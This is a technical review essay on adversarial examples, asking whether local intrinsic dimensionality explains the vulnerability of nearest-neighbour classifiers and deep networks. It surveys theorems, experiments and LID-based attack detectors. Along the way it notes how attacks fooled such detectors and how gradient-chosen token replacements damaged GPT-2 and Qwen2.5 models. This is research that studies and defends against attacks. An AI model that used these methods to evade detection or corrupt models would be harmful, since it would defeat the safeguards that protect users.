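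For inputs in dense regions, well inside one class, their theorem gives a robustness radius of at least r − 2τ when a trusted training example lies within τ of the input. This appears to be about twice what the proof supports. For example, if a cat and a dog lie just over r apart and the input coincides with the cat, the boundary is only about r/2 away. A separation of r therefore guarantees a radius of r/2 − τ. The conclusion that pruning creates robustness still holds, but with the smaller radius.

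In their experiments, pruning helped most when there were many training points relative to the dimension of the data. On a two-dimensional synthetic dataset with 2,000 training points, and on an abalone dataset with seven measurements per animal, the pruned classifier withstood direct attacks better than ordinary one-nearest-neighbour classification at every perturbation radius tested. On MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7, with 784 pixels and 2,000 training images, it was slightly less robust to small perturbations but more robust to large ones.

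*Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) later simplified the method by removing examples until the classes are separated, without first setting aside the trusted ones. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020), in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, showed that this kind of pruning leads to the best achievable combination of accuracy and robustness as the data grow. They also found that when the classes are already well separated, nearest-neighbour classifiers become robust as the data grow, even without pruning.

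### Separated classes

Photographs of cats and dogs are not noisy in this sense, since the same picture would hardly ever be labeled a cat one time and a dog another. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart the classes are in four image collections. For every image, they found the closest training image with a different label, using the ℓ∞ norm on pixel values. The table gives the smallest of these distances for each collection, next to the perturbation radius researchers commonly use for it.

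| Collection | Smallest distance from test to training set | Smallest distance within the training set | Usual radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

In every row the distance is more than twice the radius, so perturbed images from two classes cannot coincide. Yang and colleagues left out a few exceptions. In SVHN they excluded three of 73,257 training images. Two were the same picture, labelled once as "1" and once as "5", and the third was plainly mislabelled. In Restricted ImageNet they excluded three pictures that each appear twice, once as a cat and once as a dog, and two other very noisy images.

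They then proved that if points of different classes are always at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust to perturbations shorter than r. This classifier assigns each input to the class with the closest member. An image starts at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the others. A perturbation shorter than r changes each distance by less than r, so the image's own class remains the closest. The proof makes no assumption about dimension, so neither a high D nor a high LID rules out a robust classifier for classes separated this way.

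This classifier resembles one-nearest-neighbour classification, but Yang and colleagues stress that the two differ. It measures the distance to every possible cat picture, including those that nobody has taken, whereas a real nearest-neighbour classifier has only the stored ones. A new cat picture may therefore be closer to a stored dog than to any stored cat, even though cat and dog pictures never overlap. The measurements also cover only the images in the collections, so rarer pictures may lie closer together.

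The choice of norm is a further difficulty, because nearest-neighbour classifiers usually rank by ℓ2 distance, and two images 0.212 apart in ℓ∞ may be no further apart in ℓ2. Hagai and Weiss's guarantee covers ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255, the usual size for CIFAR-10, only if the classes are at least about 3.5 apart in ℓ2 distance. The separations that Yang and colleagues measured do not establish that the classes are this far apart.

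In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) study how many stored examples a classifier needs to label perturbed inputs correctly. They model each class as a smooth, low-dimensional surface in a high-dimensional space. Let R be half the distance between the two closest classes, and ε the size of the perturbation, with ε less than R. They prove that a one-nearest-neighbour classifier labels every perturbed input correctly if every point on the surfaces has a stored example of its own class within 2(R − ε). A perturbed cat is then no more than ε + 2(R − ε) = 2R − ε from a stored cat, while every dog is at least 2R − ε away.

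The number of examples needed to meet this condition depends on the dimension of the surfaces, although the condition itself does not involve the ambient dimension. In Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's grid construction, it takes about 100,000 examples to cover a 10-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 so that every point is within 0.5 of an example, and about 10 trillion to cover a 20-dimensional one. Here high intrinsic dimension does make a nearest-neighbour classifier easier to fool, because the same number of examples covers the surface more thinly.

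In a variation on the ball example, a million cats are spread evenly over a flat surface of dimension ℓ within distance 1 of q, and the nearest dog is at distance 1 from q, perpendicular to the surface. If the nearest cat is at distance d from q, the label changes once q has moved (1 − d²)/2 straight towards the dog. That distance is 0.50 when ℓ is 2, 0.47 when ℓ is 10, 0.37 when ℓ is 20, and 0.21 when ℓ is 50. In this case the absolute distance does fall steadily as LID rises. Adding more cats shrinks d towards zero and brings the distance back towards 0.50 at every ℓ, but at ℓ = 20 it takes a trillion cats to get back to 0.47.

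Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's experiments agree with the theory where sampling is dense. On two parallel planes placed in spaces of increasing dimension, a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on 450 points was perfectly robust, while networks became easier to attack as dimensions were added. On MNIST, the nearest-neighbour classifier was 78 per cent accurate on perturbed images that reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained network (one whose training includes perturbed images) to zero, but the attack had targeted the network. A second attack moved images away from neighbours of the correct class and towards neighbours of other classes. It fooled the nearest-neighbour classifier and left the network's answers unchanged. Some of the resulting images had begun to look like the digit the nearest-neighbour classifier named, which makes it less clear that its answers were errors.

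Hagai and Weiss address their disagreement with Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri by arguing that separated classes are the relevant case, because researchers choose perturbation radii small enough to preserve the true label. If the classes are a distance d₀ apart, a one-nearest-neighbour classifier is fully robust on its training images to perturbations up to d₀/2, because each training image starts out as its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero. They prove the same for test images only as the number of training examples goes to infinity.

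Their experiments suggest that one-nearest-neighbour classification can also do well with the data available. They made 135 two-class problems from pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures. On average over several kinds of attack, the classifier had a higher robust accuracy than TRADES, a strong form of adversarial training. It also beat almost all of 69 publicly ranked robust networks on perturbations slightly different from those used to train the networks. However, telling two classes apart is easier than choosing among ten, and these comparisons do not vary LID.

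### What is proved about labels

In *GradID*, a 2025 paper on detecting adversarial inputs, Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki write that Amsaleg and colleagues proved that the expected perturbation needed to flip a k-nearest-neighbour label is "inversely proportional to ID". This overstates the theorem. The theorem concerns ranks, not labels, and the perturbation is relative to a distance that itself varies with LID. Inverse proportion is only an approximation for large ℓ. The step from ranks to labels is simple for a single neighbour but not for a vote among k. The earlier *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) more carefully describes robustness as correlated with intrinsic dimension under certain assumptions.

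A claim close to the one in *GradID* follows from the rank theorem once the missing conditions are added. For a one-nearest-neighbour classifier, the relative perturbation that is enough to flip the label falls as LID rises, provided that the nearest point of another class has the same rank at every input compared and the collection is large enough for the power law to hold out to that rank. With Furon's correction, a perturbation of that size is enough with a stated probability.

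For separated classes, the first condition fails as data accumulate, because more and more cats are closer to q than the nearest dog is, so the dog's rank grows without limit. The dog also stays at a fixed distance from q, where the power law may not hold. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers this case, and the number of examples it requires to guarantee a given robustness increases with dimension. Having fewer examples does not prove that a particular input is vulnerable, because the theorem gives only a sufficient condition.

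None of these theorems shows that the absolute perturbation needed to change a label always decreases as LID increases, and the evenly filled ball is a counterexample to that claim. The theorems also don't provide a way to rank the inputs of one data set by vulnerability from their LID values alone.

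## Whether the result reaches deep networks

The rank theorem applies to points that an attacker can move directly. Against a deep network, the attacker changes pixels, the network turns them into a feature vector, and a final layer turns that vector into a label. Premise 4 covers the step from pixels to feature vector, and premise 5 covers the step from feature vector to label. Both premises matter only if the formula describes the feature vectors of real networks.

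### Neighbour distances in real feature vectors

Furon compared the limit distribution for δ with six collections of vectors. The ImageNet and CIFAR vectors come from the image classifier ResNet50, and the DEEP vectors come from GoogLeNet, an older classifier. BigANN contains SIFT descriptors, which summarise small image patches using a hand-designed rule. MSTuring and MSSPACEV are Microsoft collections of vectors that encode documents and queries for web search.

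| Collection | Coordinates | Stored vectors | Queries | Rank change | LID estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 2,048 | 1.2 million | 10,000 | 1,000 to 1 | often above 30 |
| CIFAR | 2,048 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 to 1 | often above 30 |
| BigANN | 128 | 1 billion | 10,000 | 100 to 1 | rarely below 5 |
| DEEP | 96 | 1 billion | 10,000 | 100 to 10 | often below 5 |
| MSTuring | 100 | 1 billion | 100,000 | 100 to 10 | often below 5 |
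| MSSPACEV | 100 | 1 billion | 29,000 | 100 to 10 | often below 5 |

For each query, Furon found the nearest 100 or 1,000 vectors by exhaustive search and estimated ℓ from their distances with the Hill estimator. The same distances give the required perturbation, δ = 1 − t/x. Since every query has its own LID, Furon converted each δ to the value it would have at an LID of 10, which is 1 − (1 − δ)^(ℓ/10). For example, a δ of 0.2 at an LID of 30 becomes 0.49. If the theory is right, the converted values should all follow one curve, whatever the query's LID.

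The fit was close on all six collections. It held even for BigANN and MSSPACEV, whose coordinates are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so distances take only discrete values, which violates the smoothness assumption. On CIFAR and ImageNet, the measured curve differed from the theoretical one by about 0.03, which is small compared with the theoretical mean of 0.52 for this rank change. Furon attributes this error to the smaller size of the two collections. In CIFAR, the nearest thousand vectors make up 2 per cent of the collection, so many of them lie where the power law is less accurate. The fit also got worse when Furon cut the billion-vector collections to a tenth or a hundredth of their size.

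The model failed on DEEP and the two web-search collections when the target was rank 1 instead of rank 10. Some queries needed a much larger δ than predicted, often close to 1. A few true matches among many unrelated neighbours, as described earlier, would produce this pattern. Because the fit was good for rank 10, Furon infers that the affected queries have more than one true match but fewer than ten. This is a conjecture, because the data do not identify the true matches. The Hill estimator is also less accurate at LIDs below 10, which adds to the error on these three collections.

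These results support premise 2 for real feature vectors, because a single number per query describes how its neighbours' distances are spaced. The test is a little easy to pass, because Furon took both ℓ and δ from the same distances, and it involved no attack on any image. The journal article by Amsaleg and colleagues includes supporting experiments on ImageNet, CIFAR and BigANN. Tolias, Radenovic and Chum (2019) point out in *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack* that the earlier work by Amsaleg and colleagues perturbed the high-dimensional vectors directly, which leaves out the step from pixels to vectors.

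### From feature displacement to input change

Premise 4 requires a small change in the pixels to produce the necessary displacement in feature space. The usual way to relate the two is a Lipschitz constant. A network has Lipschitz constant C if changing the input by a length s never moves the feature vector by more than C·s. An attacker who needs to move the feature vector by δ·x must therefore change the input by a certain minimum:

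input change ≥ δ·x / C

Furon gives this bound in relative form, as δ/C, which becomes a length when multiplied by x. Suppose the feature vector is at distance x = 10 from q and has to move a fifth of the way there (δ = 0.2), and C = 50. The feature vector then has to move a distance of 2, so the input must change by at least 2/50 = 0.04.

The bound means that an attacker needs an input change of at least 0.04, but it does not show that this or any other small change is enough. C is a maximum over all inputs and all directions. Near a particular image, the network may stretch changes 50-fold in one direction and halve them in another, so a displacement of 2 would take an input change of 0.04 in the first direction and 4 in the second. Showing that a small attack exists would require a lower limit on how strongly the network responds in roughly the direction of q, and the LID of the stored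 vectors does not supply one. High LID also does not always reduce the minimum, because x can grow with LID quickly enough to make δ·x larger, as in the example of the evenly filled ball.

Furon adds that some feature vectors may not correspond to any image. Image search systems, for example, commonly scale every feature vector to length 1, which puts them all on the surface of a sphere. The straight line between two vectors runs through the inside of the sphere, where no image's vector can lie. If a vector at distance 1 from q has to be moved to within 0.8 of q, the straight move has length 0.2, but the shortest move that ends on the sphere has length 0.224.

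That is a minor penalty, but the vectors of the images an attacker may use could cover only part of the sphere, which might make the detour much longer. However, any image whose vector lands within distance t of q will do, and the one that needs the smallest change in pixels may lie well off the straight line. An attacker who aims for the shortest move in feature space can therefore change the image more than necessary.

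### Steering feature vectors through images

Experiments on older image networks show that attackers can move feature vectors a long way with small changes to an image. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) altered a source image to bring its feature vector as close as possible to that of an unrelated guide image. They usually let each colour value change by at most 10 of its 255 steps. Most of their experiments used Caffenet, an ImageNet classifier, and its last hidden layer, FC7, which has 4,096 coordinates.

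The table shows the average remaining distance between the two feature vectors as a share of the original distance. The last column is for an untrained network with random weights.

| Largest change per colour value | Early layer (Conv2) | Last hidden layer (FC7) | FC7, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/255 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 10/255 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 15/255 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
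| 25/255 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

At a limit of 10/255, the FC7 vector ended at 12 per cent of its original distance from the guide, so it had moved by at least 88 per cent of that distance, a δ of 0.88 or more. By the rank formula, moving from rank 1,000 to rank 1 requires a smaller δ, about 0.29 when ℓ is 20 and about 0.75 when ℓ is 5.

This is strong evidence that small pixel changes can produce the displacements in premise 4, at least for this network. But it makes LID less important as an explanation. An attacker who can move a feature vector nearly all the way to that of any chosen image would succeed even at low LID, where the neighbours are less crowded together. High LID would matter mainly where the attacker has much less control over the features, for example because the permitted perturbation is very small or the network's features are hard to steer.

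The altered images also usually shared their guides' nearest neighbours and labels. In 71 of 100 pairs, the altered image had the same three nearest neighbours at FC7 as the guide. Caffenet gave the altered image the guide's class in 95 of 100 pairs, although the attack did not use labels, and for the other networks the figure was between 97 and 100. The labels match because the remaining layer computes the label from the feature vector alone.

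Sabour and colleagues suggest that the network's architecture is partly responsible, since random weights gave almost the same results as trained ones. When they repeated the attack on a linear approximation of the network around the source image, the distance never fell below about 80 per cent of its original value. An attacker can therefore move the network's features much farther within the permitted range than its response to infinitesimal changes would suggest.

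The method was less reliable on the handwritten digits of MNIST and the low-resolution images of CIFAR-10. It worked for some of these images on LeNet, a small early network, but others needed changes so large that traces of the guide became visible. Much research on robustness uses these two datasets, so the results for large photographs may not apply to that research.

In the flower attack on image search, Tolias and colleagues wanted to hide which picture the user was searching for. It did not matter if the flower looked altered, so in most experiments they put no penalty on the change. When they knew the whole system, searching with the altered flower worked almost exactly as well as searching with the hidden picture.

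They also tested penalties on the size of the change. With no penalty, the typical change to a colour value was about 34 of 255 steps, and the cosine similarity between the feature vectors of the altered flower and the hidden picture averaged 0.990. With the heaviest penalty, the typical change fell to about 7 steps and the similarity to 0.767. For vectors of length 1, these similarities correspond to distances of about 0.14 and 0.68, so the smaller change left the flower's vector nearly five times as far from its target.

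The attack also depended on knowing the network. Tolias and colleagues optimised flower images against AlexNet and ResNet18 together, then used them on a third network, VGG16. On one benchmark of Paris landmarks, the search score was 54.0 out of 100 with the original pictures and 6.6 with the altered flowers. Furon cites Xiao and Wang (2021), who later studied the same kind of attack on systems the attacker cannot inspect.

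The training method affects how strongly a network's features respond to small changes in the pixels. In *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot*, Rajput (2026) trained a small vision transformer, an image network, on CIFAR-10 with several methods. Rajput measured sensitivity with the Frobenius norm of the network's Jacobian, which combines the effects of tiny changes in all input directions into one number. The norm was 34.6 after standard training and 3.0 after adversarial training, but the intrinsic dimension of the features hardly differed (42.3 and 44.1, respectively).

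In this comparison, sensitivity fell more than tenfold while dimension rose slightly. Premise 4 can therefore hold to very different degrees in two networks whose features have nearly the same dimension. The comparison has three limitations. A network that shrinks all its feature vectors gets a lower norm without becoming harder to attack, so the norm should be compared with the typical distance between vectors. The norm also averages over directions, whereas an attacker picks the most damaging one. Finally, the sensitivity figures come from later runs, for which Rajput did not recompute the dimension estimates.

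### Linear output layers

Premise 5 claims that a deep classifier is more vulnerable where LID is high. Most deep classifiers end in a linear layer, which assigns each class a score and returns the class with the highest. With h for the feature vector, the score of class i is w_i·h + b_i, where the weights w_i and the number b_i come from training. If "cat" has the highest score, the distance that h must move before "dog" catches up is

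m = [(w_cat − w_dog)·h + b_cat − b_dog] / ‖w_cat − w_dog‖

This is the margin in feature space. The shortest move that changes the label is the smallest such margin over all the other classes.

This formula uses no stored examples. If someone deleted half the training images after training, the neighbour ranks would change but the margin would not. Conversely, raising b_dog reduces the margin but moves no feature vector, so LID stays the same. A result about neighbour ranks can apply to this kind of classifier only through training, since the weights and the feature vectors both depend on the same examples.

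The connection is closest in a network that has undergone neural collapse. Dong, Adhikari and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension*, summarise the phenomenon. In a collapsed classifier, the last-layer feature vectors of each class gather around a single point, the class points are all equally far apart, and the weight vectors line up with them. If μ_i is the point for class i, then

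‖h − μ_i‖² = ‖h‖² − 2h·μ_i + ‖μ_i‖²

The first term is the same for every class, and so is the last when all class points have the same length. If the weights are also a common multiple of the class points and the b_i are equal, the class with the nearest class point has the highest score.

A fully collapsed network therefore follows a nearest-neighbour rule, but for CIFAR-10 it compares the input with ten class points instead of 50,000 stored images. A feature vector at its own class point has to move half the distance to another class point before its label changes, whatever the LID.

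LID also does not measure how tightly the classes have clustered. Suppose training pulls every feature vector to a tenth of its former distance from its class point. The distances between neighbours in the same class shrink tenfold, but their ratios stay the same, so the LID estimate does too. Relative to those distances, the other classes are now about ten times as far away.

The rank theorem does apply directly to systems that look up stored vectors in a network's feature space. Image search is the main example. Another is the deep k-nearest-neighbours method of Papernot and McDaniel (2018), which judges how much to trust a network's answer by finding the training examples whose hidden-layer representations are closest to the input's.

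### Intrinsic dimension from layer to layer

For a network with many layers, premise 5 also has to specify where LID is measured, because the dimension changes from layer to layer. In *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, Konz and Mazurowski (2024) measured the dimension for eleven image collections and six networks, and found that the features in the final hidden layer usually had a lower dimension than the images. They also derived this relation mathematically, but the derivation treats two upper bounds on the network's error as estimates, so the measurements are the better evidence.

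Dong and colleagues found that the dimension of a network's last-layer features depends on training choices as well as on the data. They studied networks that predict several numbers at once, such as the forces to apply at a robot's joints, and varied weight decay, a penalty on large weights. In a task with a simulated running robot, the inputs had a dimension of 6.6 and the correct outputs 5.3, but the last-layer features of one collapsed network had a dimension of 3.6. Networks with little or no weight decay generally kept more dimensions than the outputs had. If classifiers behave the same way, two networks trained on the same images can have different LIDs at the same input.

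Estimates from different studies are hard to combine. Dong and colleagues put the dimension of CIFAR-10 images at 27.2, but Furon's LID estimates for CIFAR features are often above 30 and Rajput's estimate is 42.3. A network with a finite Lipschitz constant cannot turn a 27-dimensional surface into a 42-dimensional one, so some of the difference must come from the estimators and samples. This is plausible because estimates fall far below the true dimension when it is high.

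### Measured dimension and measured robustness

A direct test of the whole argument would compare the dimension of clean data with the smallest perturbation that fools a network. Konz and Mazurowski ran a related experiment, but they compared robustness with a property they call label sharpness. They estimated it by taking 1,000 images from a two-class data set, finding the two most similar images with different labels, and dividing 1 by the distance between them. Label sharpness is therefore high when the classes are close together, and it measures much the same thing as the class separations that Yang and colleagues reported.

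Four of their collections contained everyday images and seven contained radiology scans. They resized the images to 224 by 224 pixels and trained six convolutional networks on 500 to 1,750 images at a time. They then attacked each network with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel once by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the loss, and recorded how much the loss rose. The loss tended to rise more on collections with higher label sharpness. The correlation ranged from 0.18 to 0.77 across networks and attack sizes, and was weaker for larger attacks.

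With only eleven collections, a correlation has to reach about 0.60 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and about a third of the 24 reported values do. The radiology collections typically had about two and a half times the label sharpness of the others, and networks trained on them were easier to attack, so any other difference between scans and everyday pictures could account for some of the correlation. Konz and Mazurowski also tried a collection of skin-lesion photographs, with a label sharpness near the top of the range for everyday images. Some networks trained on it had a robustness between those of the two groups, as the two researchers had predicted, but others were about as robust as networks trained on everyday images. A single-step attack also does not measure the smallest successful perturbation.

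Their theoretical argument starts from the known result that a network's label cannot change within a distance of M/(√2·C), where M is the gap between its two highest scores and C is its Lipschitz constant. They then argue that with enough training data, C approaches the label sharpness of the data set. But this second step considers only pairs of real images, and a perturbed image usually lies off the surface that real images occupy, where the network's output may change much faster. In this argument, intrinsic dimension affects only how much training data is needed, because the distance from a new image to its nearest training image shrinks like N^(−1/d) for N training images of intrinsic dimension d.

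Konz and Mazurowski compared intrinsic dimension with ordinary test error and found that error usually rose with dimension within each of the two groups. This complicates any comparison of robustness between data sets, because a classifier that makes more mistakes on clean images may also have more images close to a decision boundary. High-dimensional data could then be associated with vulnerability simply because the training examples cover it too thinly, as in Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, even if changes in neighbour rank caused by small perturbations play no part.

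Image resolution is another confounder. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank high-resolution images to several smaller sizes and attacked a range of networks at each size. Attacks needed less distortion to reach a given success rate as resolution rose, both for ordinary networks and for ones designed to be robust. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the networks.

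Intrinsic dimension probably does not explain this effect. Konz and Mazurowski resized the images in their datasets to between 32 and 512 pixels a side, and the estimated intrinsic dimension barely changed. If the same is true of the images used by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, vulnerability rose with ambient dimension while intrinsic dimension stayed about the same. Comparing datasets such as MNIST and ImageNet would not separate the two effects, because those datasets differ in both ambient and intrinsic dimension.

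Comparing inputs within one data set avoids most of these problems, because the network, the resolution and the training set are the same for every input. Furon measured LID for each query without attacking a network, and Konz and Mazurowski attacked networks but compared whole data sets. A test that combined these approaches would record each clean image's LID at a chosen layer and the smallest perturbation that a strong attack can find. It would also need the margin m, the rank and distance of the nearest example from another class, and the network's sensitivity around that image. Each of these can affect the perturbation on its own and may vary with LID, so a simple correlation between LID and vulnerability would not show that crowded neighbours cause the vulnerability.

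In language models, the attacker usually cannot make arbitrarily small changes, because the input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and the attacker has to replace whole tokens. For a text of a given length there are only finitely many possible inputs, so most points close to a given feature vector are out of reach. The size of an attack is typically the share of tokens replaced, which has no simple relation to δ.

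Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, studied six models from the GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families with 300 passages of text. They corrupted the passages in six ways, including typing errors and shuffled words, and estimated how the intrinsic dimension of each layer changed. They also compared random token replacements with replacements chosen using the model's gradients to increase its prediction error. At the same positions, the chosen replacements did more damage in all six models. For this comparison, they did not sort the passages by their dimension before the attack, so it does not test whether higher-dimensional text is easier to attack.

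## Whether perturbation raises local dimensionality

The rank theorem concerns LID at inputs before an attack. Where LID is high, a smaller relative perturbation is enough to change the neighbour ranks. Other researchers have measured LID after an attack and often found it higher at the perturbed input than at the original. These two claims are easy to confuse. Razmjoo and colleagues list results of both kinds and write that they jointly "provide a theoretical justification for ID's role in robustness".

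Neither claim implies the other. Suppose the data fill a flat 20-dimensional surface evenly and an attacker moves a point along it. A small relative perturbation is enough to change the point's ranks, but its LID stays at 20. Conversely, an attack might raise LID by a third at every input, from 3 to 4 at some and from 30 to 40 at others, but we could not tell from this increase which inputs were easier to attack. The claim about attacked inputs also needs a separate test comparing the LID of the same inputs before and after the attack.

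### Higher estimates at attacked inputs

In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN and attacked them with five methods. For each clean image, they made an adversarial version and a version with random noise of the same size. They estimated LID at every layer, usually from the 20 nearest neighbours in a batch of 100 clean images.

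The difference was clearest in the final softmax layer, which turns the network's scores into probabilities. On CIFAR-10, the estimates there were much higher for adversarial images than for clean ones, and about the same for noisy and clean images. The earlier convolutional layers showed almost no difference.

Ma and colleagues attribute the rise to the attacker's freedom to change every pixel. A clean image lies on a low-dimensional surface, and the perturbed image probably leaves it for an "adversarial subspace" with far more dimensions. But random noise also changes every pixel, and it left the softmax estimates almost unchanged. Noise moves an image about as far off the surface as any perturbation of the same length can, because in a space of 3,072 dimensions, a random direction has less than 1 per cent of its squared length along a 20-dimensional surface.

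The number of pixels also matters little in the softmax layer. With ten classes, the layer outputs ten probabilities that add up to one, so the output can vary in at most nine dimensions. The rise in local dimensionality is therefore more likely to come from how the network responds to the perturbation than from how many pixels the attacker can change.

The neighbours in these estimates were all clean images, so the estimates describe how clean data lie around an attacked image, not the dimension of a region full of adversarial images. Ma and colleagues expect the neighbours to come from several surfaces and so together span more dimensions than any one surface has. But a point can also get a high estimate just by lying some distance from a tight cluster. If its 20 neighbours are at distances spread evenly from 0.95 to 1.05, the Hill estimator gives an LID of about 20, whatever the dimension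 of the cluster.

Ma and colleagues also used the estimates to detect attacks. But Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, produced adversarial images that such a detector classified as clean 97 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for unmodified images.

The change in LID also depends on the kind of attack. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, trained a separate LID detector for each attack and each confidence setting, which is the margin by which the wrong class's score must exceed the others. On CIFAR-10 with a margin of zero, the detectors caught 89 per cent of the images from the Carlini–Wagner attack but only 43 per cent of those from the elastic-net attack, which also tries to keep the sum of the absolute pixel changes small. At a margin of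 20, detection of the Carlini–Wagner images fell to 43 per cent.

Lu and colleagues then tested the detector on images made to fool a different network. Some of the low detection rates in this test mean little, because the images mostly failed as attacks. At a margin of zero, for example, the CIFAR-10 network still classified 96 per cent of the Carlini–Wagner images correctly. The MNIST result at the highest margin is more informative, because the elastic-net images cut the network's accuracy to about 2 per cent and the detector caught only 31 per cent of them.

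Lorenz, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *Unfolding Local Growth Rate Estimates for (Almost) Perfect Adversarial Detection*, repeated the measurements on larger networks. LID estimates still tended to be higher for attacked images, but some attacks hardly changed them. The table shows how well a simple classifier separated attacked from clean images using LID estimates from several layers. It reports AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random attacked image higher than a random clean one, which is 50 per cent for guessing.

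| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 99.5 | 100.0 | 89.1 |
| Basic iterative | 96.9 | 98.2 | 100.0 |
| Projected gradient descent | 99.1 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| AutoAttack | 96.7 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| DeepFool | 94.7 | 60.7 | 60.3 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 91.2 | 56.3 | 62.0 |

The first four attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, whose size also matters for the claim about clean inputs. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the LID estimates barely distinguished these minimally perturbed inputs from unperturbed ones.

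Lorenz and colleagues detected adversarial examples much more accurately when they gave the classifier the logarithms of 20 distance ratios separately, instead of combining them into one number with the Hill estimator. For Carlini–Wagner on ImageNet, the AUC rose from 62.0 to 99.9 per cent with the same layers and the same type of classifier. So the attack changes the pattern of neighbour distances, even where it has little effect on the estimated dimension. The researchers tested each attack separately with fixed settings, and do not claim to have solved detection.

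### Bounds on the LID of a perturbed point

Weerasinghe and colleagues looked for a theoretical reason why perturbation should raise LID. They consider an original point a, its perturbed version b and a reference point c. The distance from a to c is x, the perturbation has length δx, and b ends up at distance y from c. Let F_b(r) be the share of the data within distance r of b. If the LID of b exists and is positive, and δ lies between 0 and y/x, the power law around b gives

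F_b(y) / F_b(δx) ≈ (y/(δx))^LID(b)

Taking logarithms, and allowing for a small error η in the ratio of distances, puts LID(b) between two bounds:

ln(F_b(y)/F_b(δx)) / ln(y/(δx) + η) and ln(F_b(y)/F_b(δx)) / ln(y/(δx) − η)

Weerasinghe and colleagues conclude that LID increases with the size of the perturbation. A larger δ makes the denominators smaller, which would raise both bounds if nothing else changed. But it also makes the numerator smaller, because a ball of radius δx holds more of the data as δ grows.

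If F_b(r) = c·r^m, the numerator is m·ln(y/(δx)), so without η the quotient is m for every δ. With m = 10 and y = 1, the quotient is 10 both for a perturbation of length 0.1 (23.0/2.30) and for one of length 0.5 (6.93/0.693). With a fixed η of 0.1, the bounds are 9.96 and 10.04 at the shorter length and 9.34 and 10.80 at the longer one. The lower bound falls as the perturbation grows, so the bounds alone do not imply that LID rises.

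The evidence that perturbation raises LID is therefore empirical and comes from measurements such as those of Ma and colleagues. Weerasinghe and colleagues also checked their bounds on benchmark datasets, but the bounds can hold whether or not LID rises. The quotient is unstable when δ is close to zero, since a very small ball around b may contain no data.

### Points above the data

A simple model shows how leaving the data can raise the measured dimension. Suppose the data lie evenly on a flat sheet of dimension m, and an attack lifts a point to height h above it. A ball of radius r around the lifted point does not reach the sheet until r exceeds h. After that, by Pythagoras's theorem, it cuts out a disc of radius √(r² − h²), so

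F(r) = c·(r² − h²)^(m/2) for r > h

Putting this into the formula r·F′(r)/F(r) gives

ID(r) = m·r² / (r² − h²)

With m = 20, h = 0.5 and r = 1, this is 20/0.75, or about 26.7, compared with 20 for a point on the sheet at the same radius. The ID is higher because no data point can be nearer than h, so the distances are squeezed into the range between h and r. The table gives ID(1) at several heights.

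| Height h | Sheet of dimension 5 | Sheet of dimension 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 5.1 | 20.2 |
| 0.25 | 5.3 | 21.3 |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 26.7 |
| 0.75 | 11.4 | 45.7 |
| 0.9 | 26.3 | 105.3 |

The relative increase is the same for both sheets, because the factor r²/(r² − h²) does not involve m. Lorenz and colleagues found a matching pattern in a network trained on CIFAR-10. The distances to the nearest few neighbours, as fractions of the distance to the twentieth, were much smaller for clean images than for images attacked with the fast gradient sign method.

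Strictly speaking, the lifted point has no LID. For r below h, F(r) and F′(r) are both zero, so the formula has no value. The definition in *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection* (Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues, 2024) requires F to be non-zero around r, so there is no limit to take as r shrinks to zero. Lifting the point does raise the dimension at the scale of its neighbours, which is what the Hill estimator measures. With many neighbours out to distance 1, the estimator would give about 27 for the point at height 0.5.

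This is a problem for the bounds, which assume that the LID of b exists, and for the "theoretical LID" that Ma and colleagues assign to an adversarial image. Adding a little noise to the data in every direction would make F positive at all radii and restore the limit. But the limit would then equal the ambient dimension D for both clean and perturbed points, so it would not distinguish them.

The quotient in the bounds does grow in this model if the move goes partly along the sheet. Suppose the move's upward component is 0.8 of its length and its sideways component is 0.6, with m = 20 and y = 1. Without η, the quotient is 27.1 for a move of length 0.25 and 32.2 for one of length 0.5. If the move goes straight up, the quotient is undefined, because the ball of radius δx only touches the sheet and F_b(δx) is zero.

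*LDReg* (2024), a paper on training networks without labels, explains that models that place data on a surface treat any distance from it as error, whereas LID describes the whole local distribution without separating surface from error. Distance from the surface can therefore look like extra dimensions.

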